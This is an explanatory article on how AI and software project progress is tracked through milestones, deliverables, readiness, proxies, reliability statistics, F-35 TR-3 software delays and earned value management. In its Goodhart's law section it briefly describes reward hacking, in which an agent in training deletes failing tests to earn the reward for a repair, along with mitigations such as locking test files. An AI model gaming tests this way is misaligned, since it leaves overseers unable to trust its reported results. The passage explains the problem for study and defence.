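# Tracking AI software progress: milestones, deliverables and readiness

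## What are software milestones, deliverables and readiness?

A software milestone is a stated event or level of performance that marks progress in a software project and that an observer can judge as reached or not. A deliverable is a product that the project must hand over, such as a dataset, a test report or a working system. Readiness is the degree to which evidence shows that a system works for a stated use under the conditions of that use. Managers, funders, regulators and forecasters use these ideas to judge whether a project is on schedule and whether its product is fit for use. In artificial intelligence (AI), these judgments also matter outside the project because governments write rules and companies plan safety reviews based on how fast the systems improve.

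Suppose a team is building an AI agent to fix software bugs. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. This one reads a bug report, searches the code, edits it and runs the tests. The team's milestone for June might be that the agent fixes 70 out of 100 bugs that were not in its training data. Its deliverables are a collection of practice bugs, a report on the June test and the agent itself. The customer, a payments company, wants to leave the agent running overnight on live code with no engineer checking the changes. Readiness is whether the agent is fit for that specific use. The team could reach the milestone on time and hand over every deliverable, and the agent could still not be ready. For instance, the 100 bugs might have come from small public libraries with thorough tests, while the payments code has hardly any tests.

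### Events, products and dates

The Project Management Institute's lexicon, PMI (2024), defines a milestone broadly, as "a significant point or event". SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, reproduces a narrower 1998 definition from the engineering association IEEE in its entry *Milestone (glossary)* (2025): "a scheduled event used to measure progress". AI teams often commit to a level of performance instead of an event, because nobody can list in advance the changes that will make a model better at repairing code. PMI says deliverables must be "unique and verifiable", so that someone can check them against acceptance criteria, the conditions a product must meet before the customer accepts it.

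A schedule links activities in order and gives them dates, durations and resources. Milestones are points in the schedule that have no duration and consume no resources, according to *Capturing All Effort*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. For example, "training complete" is a milestone that marks the end of the activity "train the agent", and it needs clear conditions for completion. GAO also warns against using too many milestones. A plan crowded with them hides the work most likely to cause delay, and ticking them off gives a manager no basis for forecasting later dates.

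The longest chain of dependent activities, the critical path, sets the earliest possible finish. The bug-fixing team cannot begin practice training until it has practice bugs, so a month's delay in collecting them may delay the finish by a month, whereas the user manual can run late without delaying it. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* adds the baseline, the agreed version of the schedule. Managers measure performance against it and cannot tell whether a project is behind schedule without it.

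Readiness is not placed on the schedule in the same way, and the closest everyday notion is what PMI calls the definition of done, a checklist of everything a deliverable must satisfy before a customer can use it. Engineers also grade readiness on the nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. Both the checklist and the scale must be applied to a specific use, because an agent that drafts repairs for an engineer to read can be ready long before the same agent is ready to change code alone. A test score by itself is weak evidence of readiness for either use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

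### Building the agent

Developers build such an agent in overlapping stages, and each stage produces something that a schedule can name.

Developing a model starts with data. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University built a large model with a strong emphasis on coding. The team trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens, the short fragments into which software cuts text. For software repair, it gathered about 10 million pairs, each linking an issue (a written report of a bug or a request) to a pull request (the change a programmer proposed in response). To get more pairs without adding noise, the team loosened its rules on which code collections to admit and tightened its filter on individual issues.

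During pretraining, the developers feed this material through a neural network, which is made of simple, connected computing units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network predicts wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this stage takes weeks or months and, at the frontier, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has been trained on a great deal of code but has had little practice in completing a repair from start to finish.

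In reinforcement learning, a model practises by attempting tasks. A scoring rule rewards or penalises each result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights towards behaviour that earned reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia model, describes this process for bug fixing. For each attempt, the agent works in a separate, isolated copy of a code repository until it has produced a patch. A set of tests then determines whether it receives the full reward or none.

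*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding model, separates the two things that tests must check. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the broken code and must pass after the repair, which shows that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair and must still pass, which shows that the repair broke nothing they cover. A practice task therefore consists of a description, an environment in which the code runs, and these tests. Such tasks take a lot of work to produce because real repositories depend on different software and are built and tested in different ways. Careless construction can produce environments that never run the intended tests. A team could therefore report 10,000 finished environments, roughly the number of real software-engineering environments used for GLM-5, and be much further from its goal than that number implies.

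The team evaluates the model on tasks kept out of training. Many developers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for bug fixing, a model receives the codebase and a bug report from a real open-source project and must write a change that passes the project's own tests. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The Nemotron 3 Super and KAT-Coder teams both trained their models under several harnesses, and the KAT-Coder team did so expressly to keep the model from adapting to only one. Developers usually alternate between this kind of training and testing until the results meet their specification, so the end of the stage is hard to date.

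Finally, release means combining the model with the other parts of a product, such as a code editor, access controls and filters, and making it available inside the company or to customers. The team then watches for failures and sends out updates. These updates can make an agent more ready after release, but it can also become less ready if the customer's code changes and the agent does not.

### What counts as software

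Software includes everything in this process that engineers can copy as a file: the program code, the data, the training methods and the learned weights. The weights are unusual because no programmer writes them and nobody can tell by reading them what the system will do. Hardware means the chips, the memory and the power supply. Everyday use of the word "compute" blurs this distinction, but it usually means the amount of calculation the hardware provides.

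GLM-5 shows that software can be separated from the chips it runs on, but that this takes work. Its developers adapted the same model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's, and each platform needed its own tuning, down to the small routines that run on the chip. Software progress can also depend on fine details. In GLM-5's reinforcement learning, one routine picks out the most relevant earlier pieces of text for the model to attend to. When the team used fast versions of this routine that could give slightly different answers on identical input, performance fell drastically after a few training steps. A slower, fully repeatable version fixed the problem without any change to the chips.

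### Inputs, activity, outputs and outcomes

People who ask how a project is going receive four different kinds of answer, and much confusion comes from taking one for another.

| Kind of measure | What it counts | In the bug-fixing project | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Resources that go in | Spending, staff, compute | A project can spend its whole budget on an approach that fails |
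| Activity | Work that people or machines perform | Lines of code, experiments run | Busy teams may produce little of value |
| Output | Things that the work produces | Features, test scores, a finished agent | The product may not suit the customer's conditions |
| Outcome | Useful work that the system does reliably | Customers' bugs that stay fixed | Evidence comes late, and other causes affect it |

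Anthropic has published figures on its own use of AI that show these differences. The headline number in *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, measures activity: the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity but not quality. In March, it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with what they would produce with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company suspects that the true figure was lower.

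Another of Anthropic's examples is closer to an outcome. In April 2026 its model Claude produced over 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The fixes are output, while the drop in errors is something users of the service would notice, and it would be just as valuable if it had taken only eight fixes. The number of fixes alone would not have shown whether they were trivial edits or a thousandfold improvement.

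Everyone wants to know about outcomes, but a manager who waits for them learns of problems only after the money has been spent, so it is worth watching the other kinds as well.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants to know. The bug-fixing team wants to know how many of the customer's bugs the agent will repair, and uses a benchmark score as a proxy. Some proxies are also leading indicators, which change before the outcome does. For this team, the number of practice environments that run is a leading indicator, because it should rise before the agent gets better at repairing bugs.

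*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats test scores as leading indicators of whether AI could take over AI research and development. It cautions that rising scores can show that AI is getting closer to doing so without showing how far it still has to go, because real research has vaguer goals, longer tasks and messier feedback than any test. The paper proposes 14 metrics to be read together, because the faults of one may offset those of another.

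Proxies also become less reliable when people use them as targets. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, remarked that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. It is now best known as the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

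David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four could strike the bug-fixing project:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. A manager who picks the best-scoring of twenty versions of the agent picks partly for luck.
- Extremal: the relationship changes at the far end of the scale. Among weak agents a higher pass rate goes with better repairs, but the last few points may come from code shaped narrowly to the tests.
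- Causal: the proxy accompanies the goal without producing it. Good patches often arrive with many new tests, yet rewarding the agent for the number of tests it writes need not improve the patches.
- Adversarial: someone, or something, games the measure. An agent in training may find that deleting a failing test earns the same reward as repairing the bug.

AI developers call the last problem reward hacking when it happens in training. The GLM-5 team found that models trained to score results were especially vulnerable to it, and combined them with fixed rules and language models acting as judges to reduce the effect of each method's weaknesses.

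How much damage a target does depends on the errors in the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) define the discrepancy as the measure minus the true goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose the team generates 1,000 patches whose true quality runs from 0 to 10. If the scores are off by at most a point, the top-scoring patch is still a good one. But if one patch scores 100 by deleting the tests, it will be the one selected, and stronger selection for high scores makes that more certain.

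So turning a measure into a target does not always ruin it. Goodhart's law can fail altogether when extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are rare enough compared with extreme values of the goal itself. A manager can look for the rare, enormous errors and block them, for example by locking the test files, or can leave the measure out of the incentives. Anthropic notes that it does not reward staff for lines of code, which is a reason to give its eightfold figure somewhat more weight than the same figure from a company that paid by the line.

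### Who can see what

A manager inside the project can see all four kinds of measure, as well as the failures. Anthropic, for example, can track how often its engineers correct Claude or take over from it halfway through a task. It reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate is still a proxy, because another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic argues that measuring how much AI is speeding up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies, which public benchmarks cannot replace.

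Funders and regulators work from reports, so they see what the people who wrote them chose or had to include. GAO examined the schedules of four large business-software programmes at the US Department of Defense and found that none was fully integrated. The Army's schedule for its Global Combat Support System listed the contractor's activities but left out government testing after December 2010, which appeared only in separate illustrated documents. An official reading that schedule would have missed the tests that could show whether the software worked. Certificates have a similar limit. GAO's *Agile Assessment Guide* (2023) cites a law requiring agencies' chief information officers to certify that certain projects adequately use incremental development, which means building software in small working pieces. From that certification, Congress learns about method, which is a kind of activity,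 but very little about outcomes.

Expert readers can still learn a good deal from a report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. METR questioned the evidence from staff surveys because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that the argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before full automation. Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential channels for data that companies will not publish, such as how they divide their compute, possibly with figures pooled across the industry.

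Forecasters outside a company have only public evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on the automation of AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Outsiders can make their own estimates mostly of inputs, and Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties begin with researcher headcount and the distribution of compute. Outputs reach the public as benchmark scores, which companies readily share when they are strong and may leave out when they are weak. Systems that a company uses only internally are even harder to follow, so a forecaster may learn of a milestone months after the team reached it, or never learn that the team missed one.

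## Why is software harder to measure than hardware?

A buyer can check most of what matters about a computer chip before it does any useful work. The maker states how many calculations the chip performs per second, how much memory it has and how many watts it draws, and a technician can test each figure. An inspector can check a data centre in a similar way, by counting the racks and reading the electricity meter. If the plan called for 10,000 chips by March and 8,000 have arrived, the project is clearly 2,000 chips behind.

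The team building the bug-fixing agent has no such count. A half-trained model is a file of the same size as a fully trained one, so the team has to run it to learn how good it is. Even then, they learn only how well it did on the tasks they tried.

Hardware can be hard to measure too, because a chip's logical design may contain an undetected mistake. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain rare divisions slightly wrong. The chip ran at its stated speed and a great many units had passed inspection, but Intel took a charge of 475 million dollars to deal with the fault. An inspector can check the number of chips, their speed and their power, but only use reveals how they behave over a huge range of inputs. Nearly everything a customer cares about in software is its behaviour. Researchers can estimate software progress indirectly, from how much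 less computation newer methods need for the same result, but that measures a field's progress over years rather than a single project's progress in a month.

### Brooks's argument

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, divided the difficulties of software into two kinds in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as slow machines and awkward programming languages. Essential difficulties lie in working out what the program must do and how its parts fit together. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing it would make a team 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive, so a tenfold gain requires a share of nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that the share was close to that, and predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

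Brooks was explaining why software is hard to build, so applying his argument to measurement is an inference. He also thought it unfair to compare software with hardware, because hardware had progressed unusually fast. Its price-performance had improved a millionfold in 30 years, which no other technology had ever done. Hardware may also be unusual in how easy it is to measure, since chips are much easier to count and specify than many other things people plan, such as a school reform.

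Brooks names four essential properties of software: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. By complexity he means that no two parts of a program are alike, because a programmer who finds two similar parts merges them into one. A program therefore grows by adding different parts that affect one another, rather than by repeating the same part as a fence does. A project with 80 of its 100 parts working may be much less than 80 per cent finished, since problems can lie in how the parts interact. Large neural networks are an exception, at least on the surface. Developers enlarge them largely by repeating the same kind of layer, which takes little code to define, and the variety is in the learned weights instead.

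Conformity means that software has to fit interfaces that other people designed, often arbitrarily. Hardware has to fit other things too, so this is a difference of degree. Software is usually what has to adapt, because it arrives last or because people think it is easier to change. Repositories differ so much that a good result for the bug-fixing agent in one is limited evidence of how well it will do in another.

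Software is harder to measure than hardware mainly because it changes more. Manufacturers seldom alter a chip after selling it, so a speed measured in January is still right in June. Successful software keeps changing because users find new uses for it and the machines and laws around it change. A company can also replace a trained model overnight, but it can't easily correct a single behavior in the model the way a programmer would correct a line of code.

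The fourth property, invisibility, is the one people quote. An omission in a building shows up on its floor plan. Software has no shape in space, and Brooks observes that any attempt to draw it produces several overlapping diagrams, such as one for the flow of data and another for the order of events. He overstates the problem for ordinary programs, since engineers can read every line and can sometimes prove what a small program will do. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with under 10,000 lines of code, though the work took many person-years. Brooks if anything understates the problem for neural networks, because people can learn so little from reading their weights.

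### Learned behaviour

Engineers can check each part of a conventional program against a written description of what it should do. Nobody can write down the correct repair for every possible bug, so a team building a bug-fixing model trains it with examples and a scoring rule instead. Testers therefore have no full specification to check the model against.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described a further difficulty called entanglement. Suppose a model uses a hundred signals to predict whether a person will click on an advertisement. If one signal changes, perhaps because phones start reporting location differently, retraining the model changes the weight on that signal and may change the weights on the other ninety-nine. Adding or dropping a signal, changing a learning setting, or choosing the training data differently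 can have the same effect. They called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In the bug-fixing project, adding a batch of practice bugs in Java might raise the agent's score on Java and lower it on Python.

The paper also describes correction cascades. A team has a model that almost suits a new task, so it trains a small second model to correct the first model's output, and later perhaps a third to correct the second's. The correctors learn the first model's particular mistakes, so making the first model more accurate can make the whole system worse. A manager looking only at the first model's score would then see progress while the product got worse.

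Sculley and colleagues wrote from engineering experience and did not measure how often such effects occur. "Everything" is also an exaggeration, since many changes leave most behaviour about the same. But a team can't tell in advance which changes are harmless, so it has to run the tests again. The paper suggests remedies such as keeping models separate where possible and watching for shifts in a model's predictions as they occur. Neither lets a team keep relying on earlier test results, as it can with a hardware part that has passed.

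### How many clean trials are enough?

If behaviour is the only evidence, the amount of testing needed is a question of statistics. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* tasks with no failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

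(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A perfect score on the team's June test of 100 bugs would thus support only the claim that the agent fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of such bugs. If the payments company wants evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the agent must complete about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the company's limit, could easily fall short by bad luck, since it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

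Producing 30,000 realistic and different bugs is much harder than running the trials. If each repair takes 20 minutes, 100 machines working in parallel can finish in a little over four days. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the bugs come from 300 repositories, and the agent tends to do either well or badly on a whole repository, then in the extreme case the team has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 per cent. The team also has to detect failures, and an incomplete set of tests may miss some.

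The count applies to only one version of the software. When the agent fails on task 20,000 and the engineers retrain it, they have a different agent, and strictly speaking its count starts at zero. Discarding all the earlier evidence after a small change would be unreasonable, but the earlier trials support the new version only if there is a separate reason to think the change didn't affect anything else. The engineers may have such a reason for a program with well-separated parts, but entanglement makes it hard to give one for a trained model.

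The count also applies to only one pattern of use. The trials sample the tasks the agent will meet and give no bound for other kinds of task, least of all those an attacker has picked to cause trouble. The standard example is the European rocket Ariane 5, whose guidance unit reused unchanged software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up sideways speed faster, so a number grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the rocket was lost within a minute of its first launch in June 1996.

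Some uses need far lower failure rates than 1 in 10,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, covers the extreme case of systems whose failure can bring down an airliner. The usual target for these systems is around one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000 of them.

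Hardware engineers avoid testing for such low failure rates directly by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. Suppose testing shows that each of three computers fails about once in 100,000 hours, and the system works as long as two agree. If the failures are independent, the chance that two computers fail in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion. Physical faults in separate computers are close enough to independent for this calculation to be reasonable. But three copies of one program all contain the same mistakes. Having separate teams write the programs doesn't guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would by chance. Butler and Finelli's key point is that showing independence at these levels would take as much testing as the assumption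 of independence was meant to save. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures engineers find and fix during debugging, need excessive testing.

They argued only that statistics cannot measure the reliability of such software, not that the software is unreliable. Confidence in it therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as careful design or proof. For a bug-fixing agent, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is well within what testing can establish, provided that the team stops changing the agent for long enough.

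### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge. A new institute, ICOT, ran the project with engineers on loan from the large electronics firms. The hardware goal was a parallel machine with about 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, compared with some tens of thousands for computers of the time. An inference here is roughly one step of deduction, such as concluding from "all fathers are parents" and "Taro is a father" that Taro is a parent.

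The software aims were broader. Planners spoke of machines that would understand speech, translate between languages and advise like experts. They set numerical targets for some of these aims, including a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 per cent accuracy. But the accuracy target can't be tested until someone decides what counts as an accurate sentence, what kind of text to use, and who judges the results.

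By 1992 ICOT had built a family of parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, and reported peak speeds near the bottom of its target range. Its software included an operating system, a programming language for parallel machines, an experimental legal reasoning program and a theorem prover that helped settle some open problems in algebra. It had not produced machines that conversed or translated as the early plans imagined. That June, Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times* that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want the technology. The project's defenders replied that the funded work had been about the machine and its basic software, and that the grand applications came from the early publicity.

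People can still dispute whether the software succeeded, because the aims never defined success, while the number of processors is not in dispute. Yet the measurable target was a poor guide to value. Ordinary workstations became so fast during the same ten years that few customers had a reason to buy a special inference machine, however many inferences it made.

### New computers in the F-35

A more recent case allows a closer comparison because the hardware and software were parts of the same upgrade. The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, gives it new main computers, more memory and new cockpit displays, with software to run them. The promised hardware improvement can be stated in two numbers. UNN's *Lockheed Martin reports record F-35 deliveries with two-year delay*, which relays a Bloomberg report,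 gives them as 37 times the computing power and 20 times the memory.

TR-3 is also the foundation for Block 4, a package of new weapons, radar improvements and other capabilities. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) traces how the package changed. In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 capabilities by 2026. It now plans to deliver fewer, and to finish in 2031 at the earliest. The cost estimate had already grown from 10.6 to 16.5 billion dollars by 2021. When the auditors asked in May 2025 which capabilities remained, officials could not yet give them an approved list, so nobody could work out what share of the work was complete.

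In July 2023 the government stopped accepting new F-35s because TR-3 was not working, and Lockheed parked them at its plants. Acceptance resumed a year later with what officials called truncated software. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported in its annual review, *F-35 Lightning II*, that the developers had made the system more stable by disabling some combat functions that older jets already had. GAO found that by May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 jets that could be used to train pilots but not to fight, and was withholding about $5 million of the payment for each. DOT&E counted only 158 TR-3 jets at the end of that September, possibly because it left out those for other countries.

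Deliveries then recovered. *Lockheed delivered record 191 F-35s as it cleared out TR-3 backlog* (Losey, 2026) reported that 2025 was the programme's best year for deliveries. Nearly half of the jets delivered that year were overdue from earlier years.

Readiness, by contrast, fell. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), released in June, reports that F-35s could perform all their missions 38 per cent of the time in fiscal 2021 and 25 per cent in fiscal 2025. The share of time they could perform at least one mission fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Software was not the only cause. The audit concerned maintenance, and Air Force officials gave GAO three reasons for the latest drop: new jets that software delays had left unable to fly missions, scarce parts, and work on corrosion. The timing also limits how much TR-3 can explain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, the full-mission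 rate for the Air Force's version fell from 54 per cent in 2021 to 36.2 per cent in 2024, mostly before the first jets with truncated software arrived, and then to 28.5 per cent in 2025. The magazine reported in June 2026 that the TR-3 jets still could not fly in combat.

### Delay and the visibility of delay

Hardware is also delivered late, as the F-35 program shows. The main TR-3 processor was late because its design was immature, and the supplier delivered too few units, behind schedule and with faults. A new sensor system will not be complete until 2026. In 2024, Pratt & Whitney delivered all 123 of its engines late, by an average of 155 days, for reasons unrelated to TR-3. GAO also reports that in February 2025 the final stage of the production line was short of more than 4,000 parts, over 1,600 of them for TR-3 hardware. Lateness therefore does not distinguish software from hardware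 in this program, and cost records from many projects would be needed to tell whether software generally overruns more.

But each of those hardware delays could be measured by counting what was missing, and for the processor that count eventually reached zero. By July 2025 officials could tell the auditors that the processor was fully mature and no longer delaying TR-3. Meanwhile, test pilots were finding that the software did not start up reliably, partly because of hardware flaws, and testers saw radar and cockpit displays fail on the ground and in the air.

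Nobody could give a comparable account of how much software work remained. Early in 2025 a Lockheed spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* that 98 per cent of the TR-3 capability was in flight testing. In June the company reportedly said that it had delivered the last software update needed to complete TR-3. But according to an account relayed by UNN, the Pentagon's contract agency found that TR-3 had not met all its system-level requirements by 8 January 2026. All three statements can be true, because a function can be in flight testing without working, and a company can deliver a final update that does not meet the requirements. The 98 per cent figure would therefore have been a very misleading measure of readiness.

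DOT&E gives unusually plain figures for three successive versions of the software for the older computers:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Not yet released |
| All planned capabilities? | Yes | No | No |

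Version 30R07 came out in the planned month but lacked some of its planned capabilities. This trade of capability for schedule is easy to miss in software, because a version can be released with functions missing, whereas a jet without an engine is plainly unfinished. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports on version 30R08 in fiscal 2025, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Engineers had broken these functions while changing other parts of the code, which was conventional and involved no machine learning. This is broadly consistent with Brooks's account of complexity.

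Even well-informed readers can confuse software versions. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applied the test office's description of mostly "unusable" to TR-3, but the published review uses that description for 30R08. TR-3 was in no better state, since the office called its latest software version unsuitable for dedicated operational testing.

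Some of the difficulty comes from poor records and could be fixed. When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. The maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically and pilots under-report them, so the fleet's reliability figures miss much of the instability. DOT&E recommends automatic logging. Hardware can be just as hard to assess when records are poor. Lockheed has delivered every batch of F-35s with departures from the contract specification, including parts that crack or corrode early, and 475 of 830 such departures were still unresolved in March 2025. Officials told GAO that most carried little risk but could not produce the data, which was spread across hundreds of separate documents.

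On this evidence, hardware and software differ more in how easily people can see delay than in the delay itself, and the difference is one of degree. A missing part is visible before anyone flies the jet, but finding a cracked wing component takes years of flying or a long durability test. Most software faults also appear late, and they may return in the next version after engineers have fixed them.

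How much outsiders can see also depends on permission. On 23 June 2026 the head of the F-35 programme told senators that its modernisation was years behind schedule (Scanlon, 2026, *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system*). Two days later GAO completed its annual report on F-35 production and modernisation, which would normally give the state of TR-3. The Pentagon blocked its release, saying it contained "Controlled Unclassified Information", according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) notes that the public received only the title, and that no report had been blocked before in two decades of yearly F-35 reports.

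## How do managers judge whether a software project is on track?

A manager can't tell from spending alone whether a project is on track. A team that has used 70 per cent of its budget may be nearly finished or barely started. Earned value management, which grew out of American defence contracting in the 1960s, tracks the budgeted value of completed work alongside planned and actual spending.

### Earned value

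Suppose the team building the bug-fixing agent divides its engineering work into ten packages, such as collecting Java practice bugs or building the tool that runs the tests. Each package has a budget of $100,000. The plan calls for six finished packages by the end of June. By then, the team has finished three, is halfway through three more, and has spent $700,000.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
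|---|---|---|
| Budget at completion (BAC) | Planned cost of all the work | 100 |
| Planned value (PV) | Budget for the work due by now | 60 |
| Earned value (EV) | Budget for the work done by now | 45 |
| Actual cost (AC) | Money spent by now | 70 |

Many official documents use the older abbreviations BCWS, BCWP and ACWP for the last three, as in NDIA's *Earned Value Management Systems Application Guide* (2022), from an American defence industry association. Two ratios follow:

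Schedule performance index = EV / PV = 45 / 60 = 0.75

Cost performance index = EV / AC = 45 / 70 ≈ 0.64

The team has done three-quarters of the work due by now, and each dollar has bought 64 cents' worth of planned work. If it stays that inefficient, the remaining work will cost more than its budget too:

Projected cost = AC + (BAC − EV) / cost index = 70 + 55 / 0.643 ≈ 156

The manager chooses which index to use. According to GAO's *Project Future Performance*, the cost index tends to give a best case. GAO reports research in which a programme's cumulative cost index moved by less than 10 per cent after the programme was 20 per cent complete, and most often got worse. GAO calls the product of the cost and schedule indexes a worst-case predictor, since a late team has to pay for overtime or extra staff to catch up. In this example, the product is 0.48 and the projected cost is 184.

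A manager can also calculate how efficient the team would have to become to stay within budget. The team has 55 of planned work left and 30 of money, so each dollar would have to buy $1.83 of planned work, almost three times as much as before. The contractor on the US airborne laser programme predicted no overrun at completion, which would have required greater efficiency because the completed work had already cost almost $300 million more than planned. GAO used the earned value data to predict a final overrun of between $400 million and almost $1 billion.

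The schedule index returns to 1 when a project ends, because all the planned work is done and earned value equals planned value. Even a project that finishes two years late ends with a perfect schedule index, so managers need the critical path to track dates.

### Why "90 per cent done" misleads

The earned value of 45 includes 15 for three half-finished packages. If the manager credits only finished packages, earned value falls to 30, the cost index to 0.43 and the schedule index to 0.5. The projected cost rises from about 156 to about 233. The team has done the same work and spent the same money in both cases, so the difference of 77 comes entirely from how much credit the manager gives to packages that nobody can yet check.

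Programmers often estimate how complete a package is by dividing the time spent by the time they originally expected to need. Someone nine weeks into a ten-week package reports 90 per cent. If the package really needs 18 weeks, it is half done, but the programmer doesn't know that yet and will probably report 95 per cent in the tenth week. Brooks complained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that coding is "90 percent finished" for half of the total coding time.

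The last part of the work is also a different kind of work. Brooks's rule of thumb gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. By that rule, a program with 90 per cent of its code written is only 48 per cent of the way through its schedule.

Crediting only finished work can understate progress. If the team completes the three open packages next week, earned value will jump from 30 to 60. GAO's *EVM Process* recommends this all-or-nothing rule only for packages that start and end within one reporting period. For slightly longer packages, it allows fixed formulas, such as half the credit at the start and half at the end. That formula would give the team 45 even if it had only just started the three packages. For long packages, GAO prefers weighted milestones, which give part of the credit each time the team reaches an observable result.

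Smaller packages remove most of the problem. Suppose the team had split the same work into 100 packages worth 1 each, and had finished 42 and half-finished six. Giving half credit for the half-finished packages would produce an earned value of 45 and a projected cost of 156, while counting only finished packages would produce 42 and 167. A manager still has to check that "finished" means the package passed its acceptance tests. The plan can also mislead. GAO warns about front-loading, which gives early tasks too large a share of the budget and makes the project look healthy until the money for later work runs short.

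### Estimates from size

Earned value measures a team against the budget of 100, so an efficient team will look inefficient if that estimate was too low. Engineers have therefore tried to estimate effort from the size of the software.

Function points, which Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced in 1979, measure a program's size by what it does for its users. The analyst counts the program's inputs, outputs, queries, internal files and links to other systems, and gives each a weight. With the usual average weights, an invoicing program with 10 inputs, 8 outputs, 5 queries, 4 internal files and 2 links comes to 40 + 40 + 20 + 40 + 14 = 154 points. The organisation then multiplies this total by the hours per point it needed on earlier projects to estimate the effort.

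Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, published in 1981, starts from lines of code. He fitted it to 63 projects, and its simplest form is:

Effort in person-months = *a* × (thousands of lines)^*b*

For small teams on familiar work, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 1.05. For software that must fit tightly with hardware and strict rules, *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 1.20. A program of 50,000 lines would take about 146 person-months in the first case and about 394 in the second. Because *b* is above 1 in both cases, doubling a program's size more than doubles the work.

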